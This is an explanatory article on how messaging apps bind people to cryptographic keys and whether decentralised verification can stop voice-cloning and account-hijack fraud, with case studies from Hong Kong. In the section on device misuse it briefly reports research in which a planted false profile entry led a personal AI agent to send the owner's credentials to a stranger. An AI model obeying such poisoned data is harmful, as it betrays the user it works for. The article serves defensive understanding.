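# Moving trust in messaging from servers to user devices as a defence against AI impersonation

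## How a messaging app decides who you are talking to, and five ways to impersonate a contact

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage encrypt messages so that only the participants' devices can read them. This requires matching each person to the right cryptographic key, and most apps rely on a server run by the company to do it. Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways to match people to keys without the server, or to let users' phones check the keys it supplies. Most of these designs were meant to protect against spies and dishonest companies. Fraud with imitated voices and faces has since raised the question of whether they would also stop a criminal, or an AI system, from posing as someone the user knows.

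In July 2026 police in Hong Kong described the case of a man who had received WhatsApp voice messages he believed were from his father. The voice and manner of speaking matched his father's. The sender claimed to need HK$1 million urgently to transfer to a friend, and the son sent it. The sender then said the friend needed another HK$2 million, and kept giving new pretexts and bank accounts. The messages stopped when the son replied that his savings were gone. He had lost more than HK$10 million, and learned of the fraud only when the police contacted him (TechRadar, *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million*).

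Police say the scammers hijacked the father's WhatsApp account and sent the voice messages from it rather than from a new number, according to *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026) in the newspaper 香港文匯報 (Wen Wei Po). The newspaper does not explain how they got into the account. The role of AI is less certain than the headlines suggest. The police warned only that scammers in such cases may use AI to fake a voice. The Standard's *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge 154% to 2,020* calls the message a deepfake, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1648* (2026) uses the word "purported". A cloned voice is the most likely explanation, but none of these accounts cites an analysis of the recordings.

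### One message from Alice to Bob

To see what the father's account did and did not vouch for, it helps to follow a single message. When Alice installs Signal, the app on her phone generates two linked numbers. Anyone may have the first, her public key. The second, her private key, stays on the phone. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, a post on Signal's blog, compares the public key to the address of a locked mailbox and the private key to the key that opens it. Anyone can drop a letter in, and only the owner can take it out. (Signal really generates several pairs for different purposes. The one that matters here is the long-lasting pair by which other people's apps recognise Alice, her identity key.)

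Alice's phone sends the public key to Signal, which files it under her phone number or username in a list called the key directory. Bob's phone has done the same. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone fetches the key filed under Bob's number from the directory and combines it with her private key to get a secret that only the two phones can compute.

The method is called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, everyone agrees on a public number *g* and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to reverse. Alice's private key is a number *a* and her public key is *gᵃ*. Bob's are *b* and *gᵇ*. Alice raises Bob's public key to the power *a*, Bob raises Alice's to the power *b*, and both arrive at *gᵃᵇ*. Someone who has seen only *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* cannot feasibly compute it. Signal's protocol, summarised in *DKVE* (Song and Kwon, 2026), combines several such exchanges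 and then changes the encryption keys with every message, so that someone who steals the current key cannot read earlier messages.

This is end-to-end encryption, in which Signal's servers carry the message but cannot read it. The weak point is the number that the directory returned. Alice never looked at it, and the arithmetic works whoever it belongs to. Suppose that someone who controls the directory (cryptographers usually call her Mallory) answers with her own public key, *gᵐ*. Alice's phone computes *gᵃᵐ*, and so can Mallory. Mallory does the same to Bob while posing as Alice, and shares *gᵇᵐ* with him. Alice and Bob now each have a properly encrypted conversation with Mallory, who can decrypt whatever Alice sends, read it, change it, and encrypt it again before passing it on to Bob.

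The usual protection is trust on first use. The app accepts the first key it receives for a contact, remembers it, and warns the user only if the key later changes. It therefore gives no warning if an attacker swaps the key before the first message. The warnings also have a common innocent cause. In *Trust on first use*, written for Signal's rival Session, Jefferys (2021) points out that a private key stored only on a phone is lost when the phone breaks. The owner's next phone generates a new key and the server updates the entry, which Alice's app can't distinguish from an attack.

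Users who want more certainty can compare safety numbers. Each phone takes Alice's phone number together with the key it holds for her and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. It does the same for Bob, and joins the two results:

safety number = hash(Alice, Alice's key) followed by hash(Bob, Bob's key)

If Mallory is in the middle, Alice's phone has Alice's true key and Mallory's key in place of Bob's. Bob's phone has Bob's true key and Mallory's key in place of Alice's. Both halves of the number therefore differ between the two phones, and Alice and Bob will find this out as soon as one scans the other's screen. They can also read the numbers out over another channel, but not in the chat itself, where Mallory could alter them. Comparing keys through a separate channel is called out-of-band verification.

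A match shows only that the device in Bob's hand holds the private key for the public key Alice's phone is encrypting to. Blessing and Anderson (2023), in *One Protocol to Rule Them All?*, distinguish a user's *cryptographic identity*, which is the public key attached to an account, from their *real-world identity*, which concerns whether the "Alice Appleton" who has just written to you is the Alice Appleton you know. Two friends who scan each other's phones over lunch confirm both, at least for that day, while a phone that looks up a key in a directory confirms at most the cryptographic identity.

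### Five routes of impersonation

Mallory's attack is **key substitution**, in which the directory hands out an attacker's key in place of the contact's. In Yen's hypothetical example, Mallory changes the café in an invitation to coffee, so one friend goes to the wrong place while the other waits, and neither can tell why. Yen calls the attack "very advanced and unlikely", since it would require an outsider to get past a major cloud provider's security or a privileged insider to target a particular account.

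In an **account takeover**, the attacker gains control of the contact's real account, as happened to the father in Hong Kong. One common method is a fake security page that tricks the victim into adding the attacker's phone or computer as a linked device, which can read and send the account's messages. IntelFusions' *Chat app scams now outnumber bank scams in Hong Kong* (2026) notes that this lure involves no stolen password. Checking the directory is little help because it still correctly lists the account as the father's, even though someone else is using it. Yen acknowledges that Signal's automatic check has the same limit, since it confirms that everyone sees the same key for an account, not who controls the account. If the thief has registered the account afresh, contacts may see that the safety number has changed, but they still have to ask why.

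With a **lookalike account**, the attacker opens a new account and copies a person's or organisation's name, picture, voice or style, again leaving the real account untouched. In May 2026 a Hong Kong government department warned the public about fraudulent WhatsApp messages that purported to come from its director (InfoSec, 2026). The encryption in such a conversation can be flawless, since the victim's phone has the correct key for the impostor. Ink & Switch's *A relationship-based digital identity system* (2021) describes the email version, in which the attacker changes one character of an address and copies the name and photo, and says these attacks work "regardless of the strength of cryptography".

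**Outside-channel impersonation** happens on a channel that the messaging app's keys do not protect, such as a phone call, an email or a video meeting. *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam* (Foran, 2026) describes a father who took a phone call from someone who sounded exactly like his son. If the two had compared safety numbers the day before, the call would have sounded the same. The comparison could have helped only if the father also had a habit of moving any request for money into the app before acting on it.

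The last way is **device misuse**, where the message comes from the contact's own device and uses the correct keys, but the contact didn't write it. A thief may have the unlocked phone, or malware may be running on it. The sender can also be an AI agent that works for the owner. In experiments reported in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), an attacker who planted a false entry in the owner's profile could get a personal agent to send credentials to a stranger's address as though the owner had approved it.

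Real frauds mix these methods. The Hong Kong case combined an account takeover with an imitated voice. The hijacked account put the request in a conversation the son had reason to trust, and the voice removed any remaining doubt.

### What AI changes, and what it leaves alone

AI has made imitation easy, so it most changes outside-channel impersonation, where the attacker has nothing else to rely on. On an ordinary phone call, the victim has little to go by except the voice. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) puts people's overall accuracy at detecting fakes at about 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing on an even mix of real and fake. The paper adds that accuracy is probably lower when the victim is hurried or frightened. Cloning also now works in real time, so the fake can answer questions.

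Video is no longer much of a safeguard. In January 2024 an employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong joined video conference calls with people who appeared to be its senior officers. By the time anyone went to the police, about HK$200 million had left in 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). More recently an imitation of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and thanked the victim for his time. That fraud cost US$3.8 million, as reported by Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*

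AI also helps attackers who use lookalike accounts, though in a different way. Copying a profile photo was always easy, but AI reduces the work of inventing a plausible person or keeping up a long conversation in somebody else's style, especially with many victims at once. A presentation by the Hong Kong Police Force (2025) describes a sequence used in investment fraud, from generated pictures to fake social media profiles with swapped faces to deepfake video calls.

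AI has hardly changed how scammers break into accounts, at least in Hong Kong, but it helps them deceive the victim's contacts afterwards. According to RTHK's *Warning for WhatsApp users as hijacking scams jump* (2026), Chief Inspector Alvin Wong told reporters that the hijackers use no new technology and still rely on phishing texts. A stolen account gives them both an address that contacts trust and material for imitating its owner. The Standard quotes another officer, Superintendent Rachel Hui, as saying that scammers study the chat history to mimic how a person writes, and sometimes make realistic voice messages. The Hong Kong Police Force presentation describes a case in which scammers cloned a voice from short clips they found in the hijacked conversations.

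These frauds do not depend on a cloned voice, though. The Standard also reports a case, with no mention of a cloned voice, in which a financial manager lost HK$12.2 million, more than the son did, by following instructions from a supervisor's hijacked account.

Imitation helps an attacker least with key substitution, because the attacker needs control of the directory and sounding like Bob doesn't help with that. An AI system that was good at breaking into servers would make the attack more feasible, and a language model could rewrite intercepted messages quickly and plausibly, but the safety numbers would still not match. Comparing those numbers in person is safe from voice cloning, but friends who live far apart may compare them over a phone call and rely on recognising each other's voices. Someone able to intercept the call and clone both voices could read each of them the number they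 expect to hear.

Thieves and malware that misuse a contact's device don't need to imitate the contact either, since the message already comes from the right device. An AI agent on the device adds a new risk, because an attacker can try to persuade it to misuse the device for them.

### Three separate choices

People often describe the alternatives to a company-run directory as "decentralised". The word covers at least three design choices: who delivers the messages, who decides which name goes with which key, and where the private keys are stored. A system can decentralise any one of these without the others.

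| System | Who delivers messages | Who links a name to a key | Private keys on users' devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | Many providers | Nobody, since most users have no keys | No |
| Signal, WhatsApp | One company | The same company | Yes |
| Matrix | Many independently run servers | The server that hosts the user's account | Yes |
| Session | A network of nodes | Nobody, since the public key is the address | Yes |

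Email delivery is decentralised, but that gives users no control over keys. Signal and WhatsApp fully centralise delivery, yet keep private keys on users' phones. Mainstream encrypted apps have therefore already made the third choice, and a proposal to "move the keys to the device" offers them nothing new, though their servers still control which key is listed for each user.

Delivery matters much less for impersonation. A relay that carries encrypted messages can delay or lose them, but without the private keys it cannot write one that passes as Alice's. One argument for leaving delivery on central servers comes from Moxie Marlinspike, one of the creators of the Signal protocol, whom Blessing and Anderson cite. He holds that centralised protocols evolve faster because they don't have to accommodate a wide variety of clients and deployments. Song and Kwon's system assumes that one operator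 runs both the relay and the directory, and it moves only the checking of keys to users' devices.

Session users, like those of the older systems Tox and Bitmessage, give each other their public keys as addresses, so there is no directory that could supply a false key. Jefferys states that this depends on your friend having given you the correct address. A stranger can still send you their own address and claim to be your friend without breaking anything in the design.

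### A defence built against a different attacker

Most of these designs were meant to protect users from a dishonest server. Song and Kwon assume a key directory operator who may hand out false keys but wants to protect its reputation, and Yen considers an intruder who compromises Signal. Ink & Switch is a partial exception, because its 2021 list of complaints about ordinary accounts starts with copied profiles, though it was written before voice cloning was common in fraud.

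Rodriguez (2026) later made an explicit case for using such keys against AI impersonation in *Peer-to-Peer Presence Verification for Relationship-Bound Authorization*, an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Rodriguez argues that synthetic media have made audio, video and text hard to trust for sensitive decisions, so each remote approval should trace back to keys that two people exchanged in person. The tools were designed for an earlier purpose, and whether they can serve this one needs testing. A guarantee that the directory returned the right key prevents key substitution. It could help against lookalike accounts if users notice that the new account does not belong to the contact they verified. It does not by itself stop impersonation through a hijacked account, a phone call or a stolen phone.

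There are roughly four positions on what to do. The first is to do without a directory. Two people connect their devices directly, for instance with a short one-time code, and each saves the other under a private name. The second is to keep the company's directory but record every entry in a public log, so that users and outside auditors can catch a substituted key. The third is that people and accounts a user already trusts should vouch for a key, for instance by having the app check whether mutual friends hold the same one. The fourth is that keys are the wrong thing to verify, because they identify an account or a device, and a scam victim needs to know who is using it and whether the request is genuine.

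## The case for connecting contacts directly, with no central directory

A lookalike account needs a public profile to copy. *Backchannel*, Ink & Switch's 2021 essay on relationship-based identity, concludes that the public profile is the problem. Without a list of names that anyone can search or join, an impersonator has no entry to copy and nowhere to post a fake one.

People who already know each other can manage without a central directory, because they can connect their devices when they are in the same room or on a call together. Ink & Switch observes that people already do something similar when they share a Google Drive link during a video call instead of looking up each other's accounts. Public directories are also expensive to run, since the operator must keep policing them for impersonation, spam and fraud, and everyone listed depends on that operator staying in business.

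The essay describes a working prototype, also called Backchannel, which has no accounts and comes with sample apps for chat, location sharing and document review. Ink & Switch claims that a user "cannot be impersonated by someone else within the application". Whether that is true depends mostly on how two devices first find each other.

### From a short code to a shared key

Suppose Alice and Bob are on the phone and want to connect. Alice's app shows a nine-digit invitation code, say 481 730 256, and starts a one-minute timer. She reads the code to Bob, who types it in. The first three digits, 481, are a mailbox number. Both phones send this number to a relay, a server that connects devices asking for the same mailbox and passes data between them unchanged. Anyone watching the network can see the mailbox number, so it adds nothing to security. The other six digits stay on the phones.

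A six-digit code is too short to serve as an encryption key. If the phones derived a key from 730256 alone, someone who had recorded their traffic could try all million possible codes on a laptop within seconds and recognise the right one when the messages became readable. Backchannel avoids this with SPAKE2, a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) protocol, which turns a short shared code into a strong shared key.

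SPAKE2 is a variation on Diffie–Hellman, in which Alice sends *gᵃ*, Bob sends *gᵇ* and both compute *gᵃᵇ*. The difference is that each of them now hides the number they send behind the code. Call the secret digits *w*, and let *M* and *N* be two fixed numbers that everyone knows:

Alice sends *gᵃ · Mʷ*

Bob sends *gᵇ · Nʷ*

Bob knows *w*, so he can divide out *Mʷ*, recover *gᵃ* and raise it to the power *b*. Alice does the same with Bob's number. Both get *gᵃᵇ*, which their phones hash with the code and the messages they exchanged to make a long key.

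An eavesdropper can't use a recording of this exchange to test guesses at the code, because Alice picked *a* at random and the number she sends could have come from any code. To test a guess *v*, Mallory has to take part in the exchange herself and answer Alice with *gᵐ · Nᵛ*. If the guess is wrong, Alice's division leaves a factor of *N*, so she and Mallory end up with different keys and the connection fails. Alice sees an error and has to start again with a new code.

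Each code therefore gives Mallory one chance in a million. If she could somehow make Alice issue a new code every minute for 24 hours, and guessed once at each of the 1,440 codes, her overall chance would be about 0.14%, or 1 in 700, and Alice would see error messages all day. Mallory's chance depends on how many digits are secret. If a code has only six digits and two are used for the mailbox, four are secret. Each guess then succeeds one time in 10,000, and her chance over the same 24 hours rises to about 13%. Ink & Switch recommends at least 16 bits of randomness in the secret part, which is 65,536 possibilities or, in practice, five digits.

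The one-minute limit protects more against leaks than against guessing, because someone who overhears the code or later finds it in a message has almost no time to use it.

Ink & Switch also tried replacing the code with a link that Bob only had to tap. This was much easier for the person receiving it, but it increased the risk of phishing. There is a further weakness when the link contains the secret key itself, as many apps' links do. Every copy in an email archive or chat backup stays dangerous until both people have deleted it. An invitation code that turns up a year later opens nothing, and the long-term key that it helped to create never appeared on either screen. (Some links contain only a public key. An attacker gains little by reading one of those, and has to replace it on the way.)

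### A private name for each key

Once the phones share a key, each asks its owner what to call the other person. Bob might type "Alice from work". This is a petname, Bob's private name for the key, which Alice cannot see or change. In Ink & Switch's example, one person saves a woman called Becky as "Becky Trombone" and another saves her as "Becky 101B".

Petnames answer a puzzle called Zooko's triangle, after the cryptographer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn. In Ink & Switch's version, no single name can be global, unique and memorable at once. A public key is global (it means the same thing on every device) and unique, but nobody can remember it. "Becky Smith" is memorable and people can use it anywhere, but thousands of women share it. "Becky Trombone" is memorable and picks out one person, but only on one phone.

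A directory avoids the triangle's trade-off by putting somebody in charge. The username @beckysmith can have all three properties because a company ensures that only one person holds it. But everyone then has to trust the company, and an impostor can still register @becky_smith. Blockchain naming systems remove the company, but Ink & Switch points out that they still keep one public list of self-chosen names, so recipients still have to tell the real one from the fake.

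A petname system gives each contact two names, a key that the phone uses and a petname that the person reads, and the contact list links them. Together the names have all three properties, though neither has all three alone. But users lose the ability to pass a name on. Bob can't tell Carol to write to "Alice from work", because Carol's phone has no such entry. He has to introduce them, or they have to pair for themselves.

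The protection also depends on what else the app displays. Briar, a messaging app with no central server, asks users to choose a nickname for themselves. If it differs from the name a contact has privately given them, the contact's screen shows both. Ink & Switch objects that this again gives impostors a place to write whatever they like. WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal go further by prominently displaying the self-chosen profiles of people the user has never heard from.

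### What happened when people tried it

Ink & Switch tested its designs with journalists, researchers and designers in the United States and Europe. The essay omits the number of participants and mostly reports impressions, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Petnames worked well. People recognised their contacts by names based on their own history with them, and some were delighted that they could draw the name by hand instead of typing it. To save users the effort of choosing a name immediately, the designers let the app use the invitation code until the user chose a better one, but they found that this made the code look like an identity. An attacker could then claim "it's me" and quote the code as proof, although it meant nothing after its first use.

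The evidence on whether codes should use numbers or words is more mixed than the essay's conclusion suggests. The word codes looked like "hazel deaf hasty". The two secret words in each code came from separate halves of a 512-word list, with 256 words in each half, giving 16 bits. The journalists and researchers Ink & Switch designed the app for seemed to prefer words. But people misheard and misspelled them, especially across languages, and two participants said numbers would be easier for people who don't share a first language. Ink & Switch recommends numbers because more of the world can use them, which is a sensible reason despite its main users' apparent preference for words.

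Some users misunderstood the basic idea and, on a screen that offered both sending and receiving, copied their own code, tapped "Receive code" and typed it into the same app. Very few users noticed that they had not needed to sign up, though they were pleased when someone pointed it out.

A more serious limit is that SPAKE2 needs both people to be online at the same time. That rules out public-facing uses, such as a shop that wants a stable address for its customers, and it makes large groups tedious to set up, since each member would have to pair with every other. Supporters of this design see the restriction as an advantage, because strangers cannot send anonymous spam to someone who has no permanent address, though this does not show how much fraud it would prevent.

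### Working apps, and what the network still learns

Backchannel was a research prototype, and Ink & Switch warned people not to use it for anything sensitive. Other systems also work without a company's directory, but they connect people in different ways and expose different information to the network.

| System | How users get or check a key | What carries the messages | What the network can still learn or control |
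|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleX | One-time link or QR code, or an optional long-term address | Relay servers | Relays have no user identifiers, but can delay or drop messages |
| Session | One person gives the other a public key, which is also the address | A network of nodes | Nodes should not learn who is writing to whom, but a malicious one can interfere with messages |
| Delta Chat | QR code or link, followed by an automatic exchange | Email servers | Who writes to whom, when, and roughly how much |
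| Briar | QR code in person, or an exchange of links | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or the anonymity network Tor | Tor hides who is talking to whom, though not that someone is using Tor |
| Ember | Users check a fingerprint of the key | Direct connections over a mesh network | Observers may see which devices exchange traffic |

SimpleX is the closest to Backchannel in spirit. SimpleX Chat's *Making connections* explains that nobody can contact a user who has not shared a link or an address. A user who publishes a long-term address may get spam through it, but can delete the address without losing existing contacts.

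The weak point is the channel that carries the link. Someone who controls Bob's email can replace Alice's link with another, connect to both of them and intercept their messages. SimpleX Chat therefore lets the two compare a security code afterwards, and its app-store listing gives swapped invitation links as the reason. Few people make such comparisons in any app. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) more practically suggests showing the QR code during a video call, where it is harder to replace. This helps against someone who tampers with email, but much less against someone who can imitate Alice on video.

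Having the right address protects outgoing messages, as Jefferys argued, but for incoming messages Session also needs proof that the sender holds the key they claim to hold. Urushigaki, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Attacks on a Decentralized Secure Messenger Session*, found that the current protocol does not make the two sides authenticate each other's public keys. They demonstrated an impersonation attack and showed how a malicious server node or an ordinary malicious insider could substitute keys, drop or repeat messages, and falsify when they were sent. Removing the directory had eliminated one way to substitute a key, but careless handling elsewhere allowed another. Yu and Haines (2026), in *Practical Attacks on Session Messenger and Oxen Blockchain*, recommended changes to the app and the underlying network.

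A network with no central company still needs people to maintain its software, and Session nearly lost the funding for this. In Session's *Our Final Appeal* (2026), the foundation behind the app warned that it would shut down within 90 days, and set 9 April as the last working day for its paid staff. Donations have since allowed it to continue, and Session estimated that they would cover its infrastructure and one developer, perhaps two.

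Briar and Ember need the least help from servers. *Ember* (Alsop, Maglaras and Moradpoor, 2026) describes an Android research system of the same name. Phones exchange messages directly, with a separate key for each contact and no server that could hold a list of users. The system deliberately omits groups, pictures and Signal's constantly changing encryption keys, and its designers were not aiming at the mass market.

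Alsop and colleagues also explain why systems of this kind repeatedly have trouble reaching people who are offline. Ricochet, an earlier app that connected people directly through Tor, could not deliver messages to someone who was offline. Signal's protocol can start a conversation with a phone that is switched off, but only because a server gives out that phone's keys, which makes the server a directory. Cwtch, a successor to Ricochet, uses relays that broadcast each encrypted message to everyone connected, which hides the recipient from the relay but uses a lot of bandwidth.

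### Delta Chat's pairing, and five ways round it

Delta Chat sends its messages as specially formatted emails, through whatever provider the user likes. The providers can't read the contents of encrypted messages, though SecureJoin's *Introduction* acknowledges that they see the pattern of correspondence. SecureJoin is the protocol by which two Delta Chat users verify each other, and it needs only one scan:

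1. Alice shows Bob a QR code. It contains the fingerprint of her public key, her email address and two long random numbers.
2. Bob's phone emails Alice his public key along with the first random number, which tells her phone that he has seen the code.
3. Alice's phone replies with her full public key. Bob's phone checks it against the fingerprint from the QR code.
4. Bob's phone sends back the fingerprint of his own key and the second random number, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice's phone checks both and accepts him.

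A hostile mail server could swap Bob's key for its own at step 2. At step 4 it would then need the second random number, which it has never received, and its chance of guessing that number is at most 1 in 2⁶⁴. This chance is lower than with Backchannel, because a camera can read a long code as easily as a short one.

This assumes that Mallory hasn't seen the QR code. If she photographs it and responds before Bob does, she can pose as Bob. SecureJoin's *Securing communications against network adversaries* explains why a code should work only once. With a single-use code, Bob's attempt then fails and he sees an error. With a reusable one, both attempts succeed, Alice has two verified contacts, and Bob notices nothing. A QR code printed on a business card can therefore prove to a stranger that the key is Alice's, but it can't prove to Alice who the stranger is. *Cryptographic Analysis of Delta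 Chat* (Song, Mareková and Paterson, 2024) found that the app's codes stayed valid until the user revoked them by hand.

The same researchers found five attacks that exploited the software that stores keys, passes them on to other people and synchronises a user's devices. None of the attacks broke the key exchange described above.

Mallory needed only Alice's address and public key for the most alarming of the five attacks. Members of a verified Delta Chat group pass each other's keys along so that they don't all have to scan one another's phones. Before Alice and Bob had exchanged any messages, Mallory sent Alice an email, dated in the future, that contained a false key for Bob. Alice's app stored it as an unverified key. Later another member added Bob to the group and shared his real key. Alice's app compared the dates, kept the false key because it looked newer, and then marked whatever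 key it had stored for Bob as verified. Deleting Mallory's email or blocking her would not have stopped the attack.

| Attack | What Mallory could do | Cause | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip key injection | Get a false key for Bob marked as verified | The app trusted a stored key instead of the one in the verified message | Use the key in the message and disregard future dates |
| Group member removal | Throw people out of a group in another member's name | The app obeyed commands in the unencrypted part of an encrypted email | Reject emails with such commands there |
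| Synchronisation forgery | Send Alice's app changes that seemed to come from her other device | The app checked them with a key that any forged email could replace | Check them only with Alice's own key |
| InsecureJoin observer | Convince Alice's app that her other device had verified Mallory | The app again trusted unencrypted commands | Accept those commands only when encrypted |
| Autocrypt Setup forgery | Make Alice's new device import a private key that Mallory knew | The encryption library accepted unencrypted data as if it had decrypted it | Disable that option in the library |

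Song and colleagues reported the attacks to the developers on 2 February 2024. The fixes reached users in mid-March with version 1.44, so the attacks no longer work. Writing for the project, holga and link2xt (2024) put the total at 20 corrected issues. Two commercial audits had covered the app's cryptography without finding the attacks. Song and colleagues trace most of them to places where the app departed from its specifications, and several vulnerabilities to its support for multiple devices. Briar doesn't support multiple devices, which gives attackers fewer potential weaknesses to exploit. However, high-risk users interviewed for Delta Chat said they needed the feature, and people who can't have it may move to another app.

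Autocrypt, the standard underneath Delta Chat, is also changing. It lets email apps attach public keys to messages automatically, and its first version tied each key to an email address. The draft of version 2, *Autocrypt v2 OpenPGP Certificates and Transferable Secret Keys* (Gillmor, Krekel and Ziegelmayer, 2026), removes names and addresses from the key and leaves naming to a separate system, such as petnames on each user's device.

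Most of the other changes concern secrecy. The draft adds encryption meant to resist quantum computers. It also gives each user temporary keys that last ten days, with a new one every five, so that a message the user has deleted stays unreadable even if someone recorded it in transit and later steals the phone. Each device calculates the next key from the previous one and the time, so a user's phone and laptop produce the same key without contacting a server. An impostor with a quantum computer could still forge signatures, and the draft doesn't cover how people should find each other's keys.

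Autocrypt 2 is not yet a standard. In July 2026 the draft was an individual submission by Gillmor and colleagues, and no part of the internet standards body had adopted it. It expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. In a talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM (2026), the project said it planned to bring version 2 to users' apps during 2026.

### Using a pairing to check a phone call

The keys that protect messages inside an app can also help on an ordinary phone call. *Weekend project* describes whoarewe, an Android app that its developer built with an AI coding tool. After two people scan each other's QR codes once, both phones show the same six-digit code for that pair, and the code changes every five minutes. If someone calls in tears and asks for money, the person who answers can ask for the code.

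The QR codes contain only public keys, from which the two phones get a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman. Each phone then computes:

code = six digits taken from hash(shared secret, current five-minute period)

This is the method behind website login codes, except that two friends share the secret instead of a person and a company. It needs no server or internet connection. The developer made each code last five minutes, longer than usual, because reading digits out to a frightened relative takes time.

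*Weekend project* mentions a Ferrari executive who received a call in the chief executive's voice, became suspicious, and asked a personal question that the caller couldn't answer. A rotating code verifies a caller more reliably. Someone who has read a hijacked chat history may well know the name of a childhood dog, but the code isn't in the history, and a caller who guesses it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

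An impostor can cheat in two ways because both phones show the same number. If the father reads the code out first, the impostor can simply claim to have the same one, so the caller must always go first. The impostor can also stay on the line with the father while calling the real son in a clone of the father's voice, ask him for the code, and repeat it to the father within five minutes. A matching code therefore shows that the caller either has the paired device or has just heard the code from someone who does, although *Weekend project* tells users that it means the caller has the device.

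The pairing is also only as secure as the channel used for it. The developer lets users choose the channel, and they can scan in person or send a screenshot over any chat they trust. A screenshot from a hijacked account would pair the phone with the hijacker. The developer doesn't expect many people to use the app, and hoped at most to persuade a few friends and relatives to try it.

### When the impostor supplies the code

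Direct pairing helps most against key substitution, because there is no directory for Mallory to corrupt. To substitute a key, she has to tamper with the invitation in transit or find a flaw like those in Delta Chat and Session.

Connecting contacts directly helps less with account takeover. Backchannel doesn't use phone numbers, so a thief gains nothing by intercepting a text message. But a scammer could still trick someone into linking the scammer's device, as in any app that allows linked devices. In Backchannel the damage would be severe, because a newly linked device receives the whole contact list, including the key for every relationship. Ink & Switch says that a real product should ask for explicit confirmation before linking, which would prevent accidental linking but might not stop a victim who believes the scammer's story. The owner also cannot be sure of shutting the device out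 later, because the command to erase itself has to reach the device first.

A pairing does not protect against device misuse, because the messages still arrive under the petname the recipient chose. It helps against outside-channel impersonation only if people use it during the call, by asking for a rotating code or moving the conversation into the app.

The strongest claim for connecting contacts directly concerns lookalike accounts. A stranger can't write to Bob without an invitation, and in Backchannel a new contact arrives with no name or picture, so an impostor gains nothing by copying Alice's. Delta Chat also advertises that unknown users cannot send messages without mutual consent.

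But the stranger could first telephone Bob in Alice's voice, say that she has dropped her phone in a river and is setting up the app on a new one, and ask him to type in a code. If Bob does, SPAKE2 works as it should, because he and the caller share the code. The app then asks Bob to name his new contact, and he types "Alice". The impostor now appears under a name that Bob chose himself, in an app that he has good reason to trust.

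The attack can also target both sides. The impostor calls Alice in Bob's voice and Bob in Alice's, pairs with each of them, and relays their messages until one is worth changing. PAKE can't prevent this because it protects a code from people who don't know it, and here each victim has either given the impostor a code or accepted one.

SecureJoin acknowledges a similar risk in Delta Chat's protocol, stating that an attacker who compromises both the message channel and the channel carrying the invitation can get a false key verified. It describes such targeted attacks as feasible but expected to need coordination, such as the use of infiltrators or live CCTV footage. That was a reasonable view of the difficulty when the attacker had to see a QR code in someone's hand. If people exchange invitations by phone, an impostor needs only a cloned voice and doesn't have to break into either channel.

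Bob would have one clue if he had already paired with the real Alice. His contact list would already contain an "Alice", and Backchannel requires the names in the list to differ, so he would have to rename or replace her. An app could send a warning to the old contact when he did this. If the real Alice still had her phone, she would see the warning and could object. But Bob would expect no answer if he believed the story about her phone falling in the river, and such stories are sometimes true.

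Pairing face to face, before anything goes wrong, avoids the problem as long as both people later refuse to pair again over the phone. A family can pair and agree on this rule over dinner, but two colleagues in different countries who have only met on video calls don't have that opportunity. The same is true of someone writing to a bank, a landlord or a new client for the first time.

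## The case for keeping the directory and making it auditable

People who have never met need somewhere to look up each other's keys. A directory supplies the keys in a fraction of a second, without either person having to do anything. Its supporters argue that any method that requires more of users will leave most people unprotected. Song and Kwon cite figures of about 3 billion monthly WhatsApp users and an average of 123 friends per person in a sample of Facebook users. Someone with 123 contacts would need 123 meetings or calls to compare keys with all of them, and would have to start again after replacing a broken phone.

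Even a single key comparison can go wrong. In an example from *CONIKS*, by Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, Alice asks Bob whether DEF123 is his public key, and Bob asks what a public key is. The CONIKS system is meant to spare people that conversation. According to Schneier on Security's *CONIKS* (2016), the aim is that users should not have to manage keys or trust the company that runs the service.

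Researchers now call this approach key transparency. The company still runs the directory, but it has to publish a fingerprint of the whole list at regular intervals. Users' phones check the keys they receive against that fingerprint, and outside auditors check that everyone gets the same fingerprint. The company can still hand out a false key, but doing so leaves evidence that a user's phone or an auditor can find.

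### Fitting a billion keys into one fingerprint

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, like the one used to make safety numbers. A common hash function produces 32 bytes for any input, whether that is one phone number or the entire directory. Changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

The company could hash the directory as one enormous file, but Alice's phone would then have to download the whole file to check Bob's entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Suppose the directory has eight entries and Bob's is the third. The server hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains:

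h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂), and in the same way h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄), and in the same way h₅₆₇₈

root = hash(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The root depends on every entry, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the whole directory. When Alice asks for Bob's key, the server sends it with an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. Her phone hashes Bob's entry to get h₃, then combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and finally with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the key was in the directory when the server computed that root. To make a false key pass, Mallory would have to find a different entry with the same hash.

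Doubling the number of users adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so for a billion users the proof is:

30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

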